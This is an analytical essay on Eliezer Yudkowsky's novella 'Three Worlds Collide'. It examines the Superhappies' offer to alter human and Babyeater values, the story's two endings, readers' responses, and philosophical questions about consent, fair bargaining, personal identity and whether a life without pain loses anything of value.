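# The Superhappies' Offer in "Three Worlds Collide": Changing Values Without Consent and Ending Pain

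## What do the Superhappies offer, and how does humanity answer?

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and an early theorist of the dangers of artificial intelligence. He published it in eight parts between 30 January and 6 February 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In the story, humanity meets two alien species for the first time, and each of the three finds at least one of the others' ways of life intolerable. The strongest species, the Super Happy People or Superhappies, proposes to end the conflict by altering what all three want. Readers still disagree about whether humanity should have accepted.

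Yudkowsky said he wrote the story to "illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics" and on rational conduct. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about, and a naturalistic account doesn't rely on moral facts beyond the natural world. He says the story was widely popular but also widely criticized.

### Three ships at a nova

Ships in this future travel by starlines, which are wormholes between stars. When a star goes nova, every starline attached to it flares up, so the explosion attracts explorers from any civilization the starlines reach. The human ship *Impossible Possible World* travels from the colony star Huygens to investigate such a nova and finds an alien vessel already there.

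Its crew belong to a species the humans come to call the Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may spawn a hundred children, and the adults eat all but one. Yudkowsky states in the first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, that the children are sentient at that age. They have full-sized brains, they talk, and they protest and scream as the adults catch them. The human ship's Engineer later works out that a child's brain resists digestion and probably goes on suffering for about a month as it degrades. Some summaries get the children's sentience wrong. The abstract under the *Three Worlds Collide* entry in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography says the Babyeaters eat infants before they become sentient, which is the change the Superhappies want to bring about.

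The Babyeaters are otherwise peaceful, scientific and honorable, and they do not shoot when they have the first chance. But their morality grew out of the winnowing of children, and their word for "good" literally means to eat children. They send the humans a long, carefully composed text urging them to adopt the practice, which persuades nobody. The humans have no counter-argument that they expect to work either. The novelist Peter Watts, reviewing the early parts in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), noted that the crew have much trouble even saying why eating babies is wrong.

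The Ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and may advise but never command, tells the captain, Akon, that each species is asking a different question. Humans ask what is right, the Babyeaters look for the baby-eating thing to do, and the Superhappies look for the Super Happy thing to do. If he is correct, no argument from shared premises will bring the three species to agree, and someone who cannot bear the others' conduct has to tolerate it, stop it by force, or change what they want.

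The humans consider the last two before anyone threatens them with either. Some of the crew want to invade and rescue the children at once. One officer suggests altering Babyeater genes so that each birth produces one child, but the ship's expert on alien minds replies that the resulting adults would loathe themselves and that killing them would be kinder. The crew's best plan offers the Babyeaters no compensation. It would alter the children's brains so that they never want to eat their own young, sterilize the adults, and imprison or kill most of those who resist.

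By then the third ship has arrived. The Superhappies have a single biological system that serves as both genes and nerve signals, so they share thoughts through sex and feel what others feel. Once they had the technology, they abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. When their crew learns about the Babyeater children, grief disables them, and three officers trained to act under such distress take over. One of these officers, Lady 3rd, speaks for the species. She tells Akon that human suffering hurts her people too and asks humanity to remedy it.

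The humans cannot hope to resist. Their ship's Lord Programmer estimates that the Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, based on the delays in the conversation, and that their technology is roughly two hundred years ahead, based on their ship. The Superhappy ship is feeding on the nova debris and growing by 2% an hour, fast enough to split in two every thirty-five hours.

### The terms

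When Akon asks Lady 3rd what she has in mind in part 5, she proposes, as a starting point for negotiation, that the three species blend their utility functions until they all "mutually satisfice". A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and to satisfice is to accept an outcome that is good enough when the best is out of reach. Each species would give up its ideal universe, change enough for the others to accept it, and receive compensation for the changes they demand.

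The compensation is odd because hardly any of it consists of goods. The Superhappies compensate humanity mostly by becoming a species that humans would be gladder to share a universe with. Humans and Superhappies likewise compensate the Babyeaters by taking up a version of baby-eating.

| Species | What it changes or gives up | What it receives | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | They eat their young only before consciousness begins. They lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. | Two neighboring species that now also eat their young | None. Lady 3rd expects a refusal and says she will use force. |
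| Humans | They lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. They bear extra infants and eat most of them shortly before consciousness would begin. | Superhappies who make art humans enjoy and have a sense of humor; the Superhappies' form of love; an end to the Babyeater children's suffering | Lady 3rd mentions none and threatens nothing openly. |
| Superhappies | They bear and eat extra infants on the same terms as humans. They come to want more complex pleasures, and learn art and humor. | Relief from the pain they share with the other two species; sex with humans by mechanical aids | The proposal is their own. |

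The Superhappies would redesign the Babyeater life cycle so that the young still run, scream and raise simple spoken objections, but become self-aware only after the hunt. The Babyeaters would keep nearly all of their ritual, but it would no longer kill self-aware children. The Superhappies also protect their own core value, pleasure, by agreeing to take it in more complicated forms only if the total does not fall significantly. They will learn to joke but not to lie.

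The Superhappies offer humans a form of love, the bond that comes with sharing thoughts during sex, which the translation software renders only as "untranslatable 2". Lady 3rd asks humans to accept it as a gift, but she says that both humans and Babyeaters "must relinquish" pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.

The Superhappies' speaker makes clear that the changes are compulsory for the Babyeaters, but not whether they are compulsory for humans. She says the Babyeaters will probably refuse the deal and that "it will be necessary to impose these changes by force". She tells the humans only that she hopes they will be more reasonable. She never names a penalty for refusing, and nobody on the human ship asks about one. Akon had earlier imagined extermination, imprisonment or the seizure of children, but those were his private guesses.

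The evidence for compulsion is still strong. When Akon objects in part 3 that humans have chosen to keep pain, Lady 3rd answers that this "matters less to our values than to yours", and points to human children, who have made no such choice. When the Lord Pilot says "No" to the offer, a colleague tells him she does not think refusal is an option. And once Lady 3rd has Akon's answer, she speaks of "transforming your own species" as already scheduled, to follow the transformation of the Babyeaters in a few weeks.

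### Akon's answer

Before Akon replies, the Engineer reveals that the Babyeaters' value for a physical constant is ten orders of magnitude higher than the one in human textbooks. A test on the ship's drive confirms the Babyeaters' value. Human physicists had evidently falsified the figure to hide a weapon, since anyone who knows the true value can use a ship with a medium-sized stardrive to make a star explode. A destroyed star has no starlines, so the crew could put humanity out of the Superhappies' reach by blowing up the star where the three ships met, though they would die in the explosion.

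Most of the officers are ready to set off the explosion. Akon then points out that it would also cut off the Babyeaters, so neither humans nor Superhappies could reach them, and their children would go on dying indefinitely. He expects the Superhappies to make humanity "less than human", though not by much, and he cannot bring himself to preserve humanity's integrity by leaving the children to die.

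He also thinks in terms of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two parties does better by betraying the other, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. He had refused to fire on the weaker Babyeater ship for that reason. He thinks the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they know how, and that humanity should cooperate too.

Akon tells Lady 3rd that he can decide but cannot speak for all humankind, and then says only that "for myself, I am inclined to accept your offer". She takes this as sufficient. She reasons that Akon is not an unusual human decision-maker, so his choice is good evidence of what the others would choose. She is treating a prediction that humans would consent as consent, though no one on Earth has yet heard of the offer.

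She then asks whether the humans are allied with the Babyeater ship. Akon says no without thinking, and her vessel immediately destroys it. She explains that negotiations with the Babyeaters had failed and that their children would have suffered during any delay.

### Two endings

Part 5 ends as the Confessor draws a stunner, without revealing his target. Yudkowsky had written two continuations and challenged readers to work out the second. It would become the "True Ending" only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first continuation a day later, and a reader did. He took the labels from visual novels, a genre of interactive fiction in which a storyline often has a Normal and a True Ending, so "True" refers to what happened in the story and is not a moral judgment.

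In the Normal Ending, the deal goes through. Crowds on Earth wait for the Superhappy ships, which are now shifting crystal instead of pulsating flesh because the Superhappies have already begun to acquire the other species' taste. A quarter of the *Impossible*'s crew have killed themselves, and Akon suspects that the share on Earth is larger. Many parents have also killed their children. The humans hide this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it. Akon thinks that once the survivors have changed, they will regret the children's deaths far more, and will also regret not having eaten the bodies. He then boards, pinches his arm hard to feel pain once more, and weeps, and in the last line he lives happily ever after.

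In the True Ending, the crew destroys the star Huygens, which lies on humanity's only known route to the nova. This cuts the Superhappies off from humanity but leaves them their path to the Babyeaters. The Confessor first stuns Akon, who is sane but would keep his word, and takes command. The ship returns to Huygens and warns the colony that it has three hours and forty-one minutes, too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. The colony's President, who puts the death toll at fifteen billion, demands nine hours for a full evacuation and threatens to destroy the ship, but her own Confessor stuns her. The Lord Pilot adds "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" to the final report, and the star explodes with the crew still in the system.

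| Choice | Humanity | Babyeater children | Human deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the star where the ships met | Unchanged | Go on dying | The ship's crew |
| Accept the offer | Changed | Rescued by the Superhappies | An unknown number of suicides and killings |
| Destroy Huygens | Unchanged | Rescued by the Superhappies | Up to fifteen billion |

The third option seems to give humanity everything it wants, but a terrible number of people die. Humanity also escapes value modification while relying on the Superhappies to impose it on the Babyeaters. Nobody in the crew proposes that the Babyeaters should escape too.

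### How readers took it

There is no survey of readers' reactions, only comment threads and a few later essays. The commenters were divided, and they are not a representative sample of the story's readers. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fan-run storytelling wiki All The Tropes, lists preferring the Normal Ending among the most common reactions and treats that preference as a failure of the story on its author's own terms.

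Commenters in the original threads disagreed about whether to accept the offer. One would have accepted, partly because a species expanding that fast would probably find humanity again by another route, which would make the deaths at Huygens pointless. Another thought that losing pain and learning to eat infants that had never been conscious was a minor loss compared with the alternatives. A third called the bargain preposterously one-sided, since people value their identity far more than alien jokes and art. In a reply under part 7, Yudkowsky described the Superhappies as about as nice as aliens could be while remaining opposed to human values, and noted that some of his readers now sided with them.

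In *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a thread from a later group rereading on the forum LessWrong, one participant questioned the story's plausibility. The participant argued that the lack of any acceptable choice drove people to suicide, and that competent utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, should have foreseen this and left people some harmless options. A reply noted that the Superhappies had already made mistakes in predicting human psychology and might not have foreseen the suicides. The humans also take care to hide the deaths from them.

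Hanson doubted the whole method. He argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent and that people dislike admitting it, so an author can shift those beliefs by choosing the dilemmas and their order, and a good writer can shift them further. He saw no reason to expect Yudkowsky's preferred beliefs to be better than any other novelist's, and he trusted explicit academic argument more. An anonymous commenter under part 5 said the story had left them agreeing with Yudkowsky more, and took this as a sign of manipulation.

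Yudkowsky defended using fiction to make moral arguments in a post called "(Moral) Truth in Fiction?" on 9 February 2009. He held that a story can sometimes convey a moral idea more clearly than an abstract argument can, and that it helps readers think of the case as close and concrete. The fictional form is therefore no reason to discount the argument.

Hanson's worry fits how the novella came about. When asked under part 1 whether Babyeater evolution made sense, Yudkowsky admitted that he had needed baby-eating aliens and "wrote the bottom line first", filling in the explanation afterwards. The order of events also influences readers considerably, since they watch humans plan to remake the Babyeaters before anyone proposes to remake humans. But if the story was arranged to persuade readers to favor the True Ending, it didn't persuade those who finished it and would still have taken the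 deal.

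## Can fair terms make up for missing consent?

The Superhappies have an argument for what they propose, and most of it rests on things humans already believe. Lady 3rd never states it in one place, but her speeches and Akon's reaction to them come to roughly this:

1. Humans, like Superhappies, prefer the absence of pain to its presence.
2. Some human adults endorse pain on philosophical grounds. Children don't share those grounds, and when they hurt they only call for it to stop.
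3. Whoever can end suffering that the sufferer never chose ought to end it.
4. The Superhappies compensate the other species for every change they demand, and they change themselves too.
5. They would propose the same terms from a weaker position.

If all this is right, humanity has no good reason to refuse the offer, and the Superhappies have little reason to stop if humanity refuses. The claim about a weaker position is only Akon's impression after hearing the offer. Akon also introduced the idea that unchosen suffering justifies stepping in. Shortly before Lady 3rd turned to human pain, he told her that his crew wished to respect the Babyeaters' choices but could not leave the children to die, because the children did not share those choices and were "unwilling victims". She applies the same reasoning to human children.

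The Superhappies' speaker probably raises the point about children because humans care about choice, not because it is her own reason for ending human pain. When Akon protests, she first answers that human choice "matters less to our values than to yours", and only afterwards mentions children. Her people would want human pain gone no matter who had chosen it.

### What a child's cry can justify

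A child who calls for pain to stop wants that particular pain to end. This doesn't show that the child would be better off unable to feel pain at all. Children also call for vaccinations to stop, even though vaccinations are good for them.

Doctors face a version of this problem whenever a patient cannot decide. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that a surrogate should follow any instructions the patient left while competent. If there are none, the surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen, or, if nobody can tell what that would be, do whatever best serves the patient's interests. A young child has left no instructions and has no settled values, so the surrogate must go by the child's best interests. A competent adult, however, may refuse treatment even when the doctor thinks the refusal foolish.

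On children, this standard supports Lady 3rd's case more than Akon would like. It allows a painful injection that protects the child later, but not pain that adults merely find meaningful. Akon partly recognizes this in part 4, when he wonders why humans only partially numb the area for a screaming ten-year-old with a broken finger. If the remaining pain does nothing for the child, the humans are failing the child by their own medical standards. But they could fix this with a stronger anesthetic, without altering the child's brain, let alone the parents' brains.

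The same standard also counts against her treatment of adults. In *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, another thread from the LessWrong rereading, one participant accused her of ignoring what adults prefer while condemning adults for ignoring what children prefer. She could reply that she only wants suffering to end and never thought consent was the issue, but that would give humans no reason based on their own values to let her alter an adult who refuses.

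Even if parents who value pain will always raise children in it, protecting the children might not require changing the parents. A commenter under part 3 proposed an extreme alternative that would leave the parents' values alone, in which the Superhappies invite every human infant to leave home. The commenter expected every infant to accept and thought it right to let them go. Another commenter objected that children take too long to develop minds that can consent to anything like this, and asked what should be done about pain at a few months old.

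### The humans had planned worse

Akon's officers can't easily object to remaking another species by force, because their own best plan called for doing that to the Babyeaters and offered them nothing in return. The Master of Fandom, who presents the plan, admits that the crew's comments had extensively pointed out what the analogous treatment of humans would be. Akon remarks that the Superhappies "offered us more than we were going to offer the Babyeaters".

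Some readers had worried about this before the offer appeared. One opposed war on the Babyeaters because the next species might be stronger than humanity, and asked how humans would want it to treat them. That reader also noted that countries don't usually go to war over female circumcision abroad, and thought they had good reason not to. Another asked why humans couldn't leave the Babyeaters to their customs and expect the same in return, which is a consistent position but means abandoning the Babyeater children.

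A narrower principle would let humans object to the offer without abandoning the Babyeater children. Under this principle, a species may use force to stop grave harm to beings who never agreed to it, but may change only what that requires. The Babyeater adults then can't veto the rescue, since a conscious child dying for weeks inside a parent is among the gravest harms. But the principle doesn't permit the Superhappies' plan to change how adults of both species feel, which has nothing to do with saving children from being eaten. The crew's own plan, with its sterilizations and killings, would also be hard to justify.

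### A deal worse than no deal

Lady 3rd predicts that the Babyeaters will refuse, and they might be right to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that by their own values they lose 100 from the changes and gain 40 from the compensation. Accepting the deal leaves them at −60, while refusing leaves them at 0 if everyone then goes home, so they refuse.

Now add the threat of force, with a war that costs the Babyeaters another 30.

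| What happens if they refuse | Result of refusing | Result of accepting | Apparent gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves them alone | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| The Superhappies impose the changes and still pay compensation | −90 | −60 | +30 |
| The Superhappies impose the changes and pay nothing | −130 | −60 | +70 |

The terms are the same in every row. The threat only lowers the no-deal point, which is what a side gets if negotiation fails, so a harsher threat makes the same deal look more generous. A Babyeater who accepted under threat would be choosing sensibly, but would still be 60 worse off than if the Superhappies had never come.

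The Babyeaters could lose nearly everything they value in eating their children. A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* pointed out that they love their children and want eating them to hurt, because the pain is part of a noble sacrifice for the group. Little of that sacrifice would remain without the parent's pain or the child's awareness. In compensation, two other species would adopt the same diminished ritual.

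A commenter on part 7 asked how the Superhappies could call an offer fair when they had written and accepted it but the other side had rejected it. The commenter thought they should have offered more in return until they reached terms the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies would not, and bargained from there. In the example, they would have to offer more than 100. If they can't provide that much, no deal exists that both sides prefer to none, and someone who was only bargaining would walk away. The Superhappies won't, because the children would go on screaming. That is a serious reason to use force, but it doesn't make the result a fair bargain.

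Akon's impression that the Superhappies would have offered the same terms if they had been weak may well be correct. But in that case the Babyeaters would have refused and nothing more would have happened, whereas strong Superhappies can ignore the refusal. One commenter under part 5 swapped the roles and asked how readers would judge advanced Babyeaters who proposed a one-sided compromise and then destroyed a primitive Superhappy ship when its crew refused.

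The Superhappies seem to make concessions even to those who reject their offer. In the Normal Ending, they have already taken on some Babyeater tastes, although the Babyeaters refused the deal. When a reader asked why they would adopt any Babyeater morality after negotiations had failed, Yudkowsky replied in the comments on part 7, "They're being nice." In the table, the concession raises the Babyeaters' score from −130 to −90, which spares them a good deal of harm but still leaves them below 0.

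The humans' side of the bargain has a similar flaw. The prospect of ending the Babyeater children's suffering moves Akon most, but the Confessor already told him in part 4 that the Superhappies will probably rescue those children no matter what. Humans would be giving up pain in exchange for something they could have had anyway. The rescue seems to depend on the bargain only because the one alternative the crew has thought of, exploding the star where the ships met, would prevent it.

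Readers noticed that humans could make threats too. One had the Confessor threaten to detonate that star unless the Superhappies rescued the children and left humanity alone. Another suggested that humans threaten to hurt themselves, since they bear pain better than Superhappies do. Most people would hesitate to call a deal fair if humans had won it through such threats, and the Superhappies' threats deserve the same suspicion.

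### Merging again and again

Akon thinks that blending values might be the best general procedure for meeting aliens. But a general procedure has to work repeatedly, and a reader commenting on part 5 wondered what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting species that all shifted their values in the same direction.

Suppose a species meets a series of strangers whose values oppose its own, and at each meeting it gives the stranger's values and its current values equal weight. Its original values keep 1/2 of their weight after one meeting, 1/4 after two, and 1/1024 after ten. Strangers who arrive later also get more weight. After three meetings, the original species and the first stranger hold 1/8 each, the second stranger holds 1/4, and the third holds 1/2. A commenter under part 7 concluded that a policy of compromise would dilute everyone's values into oblivion.

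Counting everyone at once removes the advantage of arriving late. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* argues that civilizations too far apart to communicate should all maximize one weighted sum of their utility functions. With equal weights, four species would hold a quarter each, whatever order they met in. The original values' share would still shrink, but more slowly, to 1/11 after ten meetings. Unlike in the Superhappies' plan, each civilization chooses to join because it expects to do better by its own values, and it changes how it acts but not what it wants. On the numbers above, the Babyeaters would not expect to gain, so they would stay out.

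These fractions overstate the loss where values don't clash. A species that loves music and one that loves mathematics could merge and both remain nearly satisfied. But where values do clash, the Superhappies are hardly merging. Humans lose all their pain, rather than half or a third of it, while the Superhappies make their concessions on matters such as art and humor, where they give up much less.

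### One captain's yes

Lady 3rd uses the answer of Akon, an unexceptional captain, to predict what other humans would decide, but the prediction is poor. Most of his officers were at first ready to die rather than accept the offer, and in the True Ending the next person to take command reverses his decision. A commenter under part 3 compared the negotiation to asking Columbus to speak for Eurasia.

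A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* suggested that she might make this mistake because Superhappies can pass skills to one another through sex, so she may expect any one of them to decide about as well as another. Humans can't do that, and in a crisis they would look for someone better than average, so Akon's ordinariness is a poor reason to trust his answer.

Even a better forecast of humanity's answer wouldn't have made up for not asking. A surgeon who knows that nineteen in twenty patients agree to an operation still has to ask each one. Buchanan and Brock let a surrogate guess what a patient would have wanted only when the patient can't answer. Humanity can answer, and the Superhappies have time to ask, since they plan to deal with the Babyeaters first.

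A vote on Earth would be an improvement, but a majority who want their minds changed can't consent for those who don't. One reader proposed letting individuals of all three species choose their own mixture of traits. Everyone altered would then have agreed to it. The Superhappies would have to tolerate the pain of those who declined and their children.

### Would the same people come out the other side?

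Two commenters under part 5 argued over whether the offer amounts to murder. One said that a lobotomy would end them as a person even if their body lived on, and that so would a forced procedure that turned them into someone completely different with no harmful side effects. They called doing this to a whole species genocide. The other agreed that altering a brain enough kills the original person, because that person loses their future, but denied that forcing people to behave differently is murder or that a culture is a person who can be murdered. They argued that baby-eating could end without altering any conscious mind if someone kept adults and children apart and changed only the young who were not yet conscious. A third reader asked whether a change that counts as a death should also count as a birth.

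By the end the two agreed that a large enough change kills a person, so the question is how large this one would be. Akon expects art, stories and love to survive it, and a commenter under part 7 pointed out that people already change a great deal between five and twenty-five. But another reader predicted that removing pain would unbalance the rest of the mind, and that each repair would require another. The Superhappies have no model of a sane human who can't suffer, so this reader expected them to fall back on their own psychology and produce something more Superhappy than human. The reader thought more of humanity would survive if humans made the changes themselves. The story doesn't show who is right, because the Normal Ending stops as Akon goes aboard.

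Whether the terms can be fair also depends on the size of the change, because compensation has to reach the people who gave something up. The humans who give up pain are offered the Superhappies' art and form of love in return, but if the change is so large that they don't survive as the same people, someone else receives those benefits. The many who kill themselves in the Normal Ending evidently fear something like this. Akon can't follow their reasoning, and asks himself whether being dead is a smaller change.

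### Counteroffers nobody made

Lady 3rd calls her terms a starting point for further negotiation, yet Akon doesn't ask her to change any of them. Readers suggested several changes he could have asked for. The best was to have humans grow up with pain turned off but let anyone who decided they wanted it turn it on.

This fully answers the argument from children, because nobody would feel pain without choosing to. The Superhappies would still share the pain of adults who used the switch, but Lady 3rd has said that her species could edit its own empathy if it had to. The harder problem is that someone who has never felt pain would have little idea what they were choosing. Pain might die out in a few generations anyway, though adults would at least have been free to keep it.

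Another reader suggested that humans give up only bodily pain and the most severe anxiety and depression, accept the Superhappies' form of love, and tell the Superhappies that they needn't change at all. Akon didn't try anything like this, perhaps because he was exhausted and Lady 3rd was pressing him to hurry. Neither side had much idea what the other could accept.

A recent LessWrong post, *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, takes up this last difficulty. It argues that the characters treat their conflict as a clash of values without ruling out a misunderstanding. It says each species should have restated the others' core beliefs before negotiating and asked them how accurate the restatement was. A commenter objected that this rejects the story's premise, much like asking whether the trolley has brakes in the trolley problem, where one must choose between letting a runaway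 trolley kill several people and diverting it to kill one. The commenter added that the translation system is practically a superintelligent AI, so doubts about its accuracy are out of place.

The post misses its best evidence by wrongly saying that the Superhappies claim to understand why humans value pain. In part 3, Lady 3rd says nearly the opposite, that her people are "still trying to untangle" how humans can prefer pleasure and yet endorse theories that defend pain. The story itself includes this misunderstanding, so a reader can point to it without rejecting the premise. In a smaller example in part 5, Akon nods after hearing the terms, and Lady 3rd asks whether a nod means agreement. He has to tell her that it only means he has heard.

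More talk would probably not have saved the peace with the Babyeaters, since everyone understood well enough what happened to the children. On human pain, however, Lady 3rd says her people don't know whether humans kept it by mistake, because they never thought the matter through, or because they truly want something different. In either of the first two cases, an explanation might have won humanity's consent and made force unnecessary. By the time she makes the offer, her cultural translator has gone from version 3 to version 16, but she never says her people have found the answer.

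## Would a life without pain lose anything of value?

Lady 3rd's people don't know whether humans kept pain by mistake or because they want it. The question is hard partly because her demand covers bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, which are different things. Bodily pain warns of injury and also feels bad. These can be separated, since some patients on morphine report that a pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Embarrassment and heartbreak respond to facts about other people, such as that they think less of you or have stopped loving you. A person could sensibly want to lose some of these and keep others.

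The demand also leaves out grief, which the Superhappies can still feel, since their first speaker weeps on learning that human sex doesn't join minds. Humans who took the deal might therefore still mourn their dead. But the Normal Ending hints that grief would end too, because the crowds are waiting for their sorrows to end and Akon's heart breaks "for the very last time".

### Pain as a warning

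Children born unable to feel pain show how much pain is worth as a warning. James Cox and colleagues examined six such children from families in northern Pakistan in *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain* (2006). The children could feel touch, pressure, warmth and cold, but no injury had ever hurt them. All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly when very young, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. Another boy, who first drew the researchers' attention, put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theater. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

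Deleting bodily pain without replacing it would clearly be a bad idea for humans as they are, but something else might serve the same purpose. In *Serious Stories*, an essay Yudkowsky posted a few weeks before the novella, he suggests replacing pain with an urge not to do certain things, one that lacks pain's intolerable quality. He guesses that this is possible but admits he doesn't know all the rules that govern minds.

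The surgeon Paul Brand tried to replace pain with artificial warning signals. Leprosy destroys the nerves that carry pain, so his patients kept injuring their hands and feet. As he and Philip Yancey describe in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), his team built sensors that warned patients of dangerous pressure with sounds or lights. Patients ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish what they were doing. Electric shocks got their attention, but patients then switched the device off.

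A commenter under *Serious Stories* thought the worst thing about pain is that it is "pushy", since a stubbed toe holds your attention, and that people could safely delete this quality. Brand's experience suggests that the pushiness is what protects people. But his signals came from outside, and patients could overrule them. A replacement inside the mind could be much harder to ignore without being horrible, just as the urge to sneeze is insistent but hardly hurts.

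Good enough medicine would also make the warning less important. Another commenter answered Yudkowsky's example of a finger in a fire with "Just regenerate the finger." The Superhappies could probably do that. If they supplied both the medicine and the painless urge, it's hard to see what humans would lose by giving up the pain of a burn.

### Pain about other people

When Lady 3rd first raises the subject of pain, Akon defends the pain of sympathy rather than bodily pain. He points out that her people hurt when others hurt, and concludes that they too must sometimes prefer pain to pleasure. He asks whether they wouldn't feel less like the people they wanted to be without that sympathy.

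She replies that Akon has misread the evidence. The Superhappies would hurt when others hurt if they prized sympathetic pain. But they would also hurt if they had a general ability to feel what others feel and had never made an exception for pain, which she says is what happened. Akon would observe the same thing either way, so if he started out 20% confident that they prize the pain, he should still be 20% confident. She adds that if her people ever meet a species they can't repair, they will edit their empathy to leave out pain and add an urge to relieve it.

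Events on her ship support her view, since sympathetic pain disables most of the crew just when the Babyeater children need help. A person who wanted to relieve suffering without sharing it might do more good.

A reader commenting on part 3 thought Akon would have done better to argue that humans don't treasure their pain but don't know how to remove it without damaging things they do treasure. The reader thought Lady 3rd should understand this at once, because she had just given a similar reason for keeping her sympathetic pain. Removing it would complicate a simple faculty, and she would rather try everything else first.

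The Engineer gives a different defense of pain in the epilogue. He has just helped destroy his home planet, and the blast will reach the ship within minutes. The Lady Sensory tells him he doesn't have to hurt, because the former Confessor could stun him and he would never wake up. He refuses because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right."

This is circular as an argument against the Superhappies, since whether they are right is what's in dispute. But the scene is a good test because his pain has no use left. It can't warn him of anything or make him act better next time. If it has any value, that must be because it is the right response to fifteen billion deaths he helped to cause. The Lord Pilot, who feels numb, seems to think it does have value, and tells him that it could be worse: "You could not hurt."

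Many people have a similar intuition about love. Someone who learned that their partner would feel no sorrow at their death, only an urge to arrange the funeral, might well feel that something was missing. But they probably wouldn't want the partner to suffer for years. Even the Engineer admits to wishing that the blast would hurry up. He also chooses his pain for himself, which gives him no reason to insist that anyone else feel it.

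Embarrassment is easier to give up. It helps people notice when they have misjudged how others see them, and it gives them a reason to take care. A calm awareness of other people's opinions might do both, if it came with a wish to treat them well.

The Confessor, who lived through a much crueler age, values pain least of anyone on the ship. He tells Akon that if his own suffering meant anything, it was as part of what people had to endure to reach a better world. He also says that humanity nearly took the Superhappies' path during its early biotechnology revolution, and that Akon might not be able to imagine how attractive a life without pain can sound.

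### Why painless utopias put readers off

Yudkowsky had been working on the same question in Fun Theory, his series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. *Serious Stories* begins from the observation, which he shares with George Orwell, that nobody would want to live in any utopia yet written. Writing manuals say that stories need conflict, and the blunter ones say they need pain. Yudkowsky found that stories in which everything goes right are excruciating to read. This suggests an argument:

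1. A world without pain or sorrow contains no stories worth reading.
2. Nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.
3. A good life therefore needs some pain.

He doesn't accept this argument as it stands. The second step is weak, because people enjoy reading about murders and shipwrecks but are glad to avoid both. He notes that most people go years without assassins shooting at them and don't find their lives emptier. The first step may also be wrong if stories need striving, which doesn't always hurt.

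He suggests that tragedies dominate literature because human happiness is too mild. He says a novice can cause intense pain in seconds with a kick, while an equally intense pleasure would take great skill and hours of work, if anyone could produce it at all. Stories have to exaggerate feelings to reach a reader, and pain is easier to exaggerate. If he is right, readers' distaste for utopias reflects how human brains currently work, and people with better-built brains might not share it.

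Orwell had another explanation, that people can only picture happiness as relief, so a roast goose delights a poor family more than a rich one. If he was right about life as well as literature, removing pain would make pleasures like the goose dull. Yudkowsky doubts this has to be so. He has never heard that people born without pain find a shortage of pleasure unbearable, and he guesses that a redesigned mind could enjoy every meal as much as someone who had once starved.

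Even so, he doesn't endorse abolishing pain. He favors removing the kinds of pain that grind people down and making people strong enough to bear the rest, which he calls the path of courage. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, but "no broken people". He would keep the pain of a burned finger, the guilt of having burned a friend's finger, and the pain of a breakup. One reason is that he doesn't know how many large pieces of human nature anyone could delete before the rest collapsed into something simpler, such as a pleasure maximizer.

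A commenter objected that all pain is tolerable or none is, and asked Yudkowsky to define his terms. The line between tolerable and intolerable pain is certainly hard to draw, though doctors treat severe pain without drawing it exactly. Yudkowsky worries more about whether people would keep to it. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery wouldn't think their world had already changed enough, and they might go on to abolish heartbreak. He also wonders whether he prefers the path of courage only because it is the smaller change. He ends the essay by saying that he doesn't know.

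In the True Ending, the Lord Pilot's last message celebrates being occasionally unhappy, even though preserving that takes up to fifteen billion lives. Yudkowsky's own essay comes nowhere near justifying that many deaths.

### Pearce and gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, wants to remove suffering from all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he predicts that it may be possible to date the last unpleasant experience, perhaps a minor pain in an obscure sea creature. He argues that pain and low moods evolved because they helped genes spread, and that this origin gives people no reason to keep them.

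Pearce wants to raise the level around which a person's moods vary, without replacing the variation with uniform bliss. People would still feel better about some things than others, and he calls these differences gradients of well-being. Raising the level in this way could in principle leave a person's preferences unchanged.

| Experience | Now | With 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| A hand on a hot stove | −80 | 20 |
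| An ordinary afternoon | 10 | 110 |
| An evening with friends | 40 | 140 |

The change preserves the order of the outcomes and the gaps between them, and choices under risk stay the same too. An even chance of the stove or the evening averages −20 now, which is 30 less than the ordinary afternoon. After the change it averages 80, which is still 30 less than the afternoon. Yudkowsky notes that the two columns describe the same utility function for a being that only maximizes expected utility.

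But human brains, as he also points out, have separate circuits for reward and punishment, so an engineer couldn't just add a constant. Nobody knows whether a person would pull their hand off a hot stove as fast if the stove felt mildly pleasant and everything else felt wonderful.

Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports Pearce's argument that lifelong happiness should be possible because some people endure lifelong depression. He hopes to combine the energy and optimism of mania with stability and sanity. The comparison with depression makes his goal more plausible, but it doesn't show that a happy person's moods would track events well, since the moods of people with lifelong depression don't.

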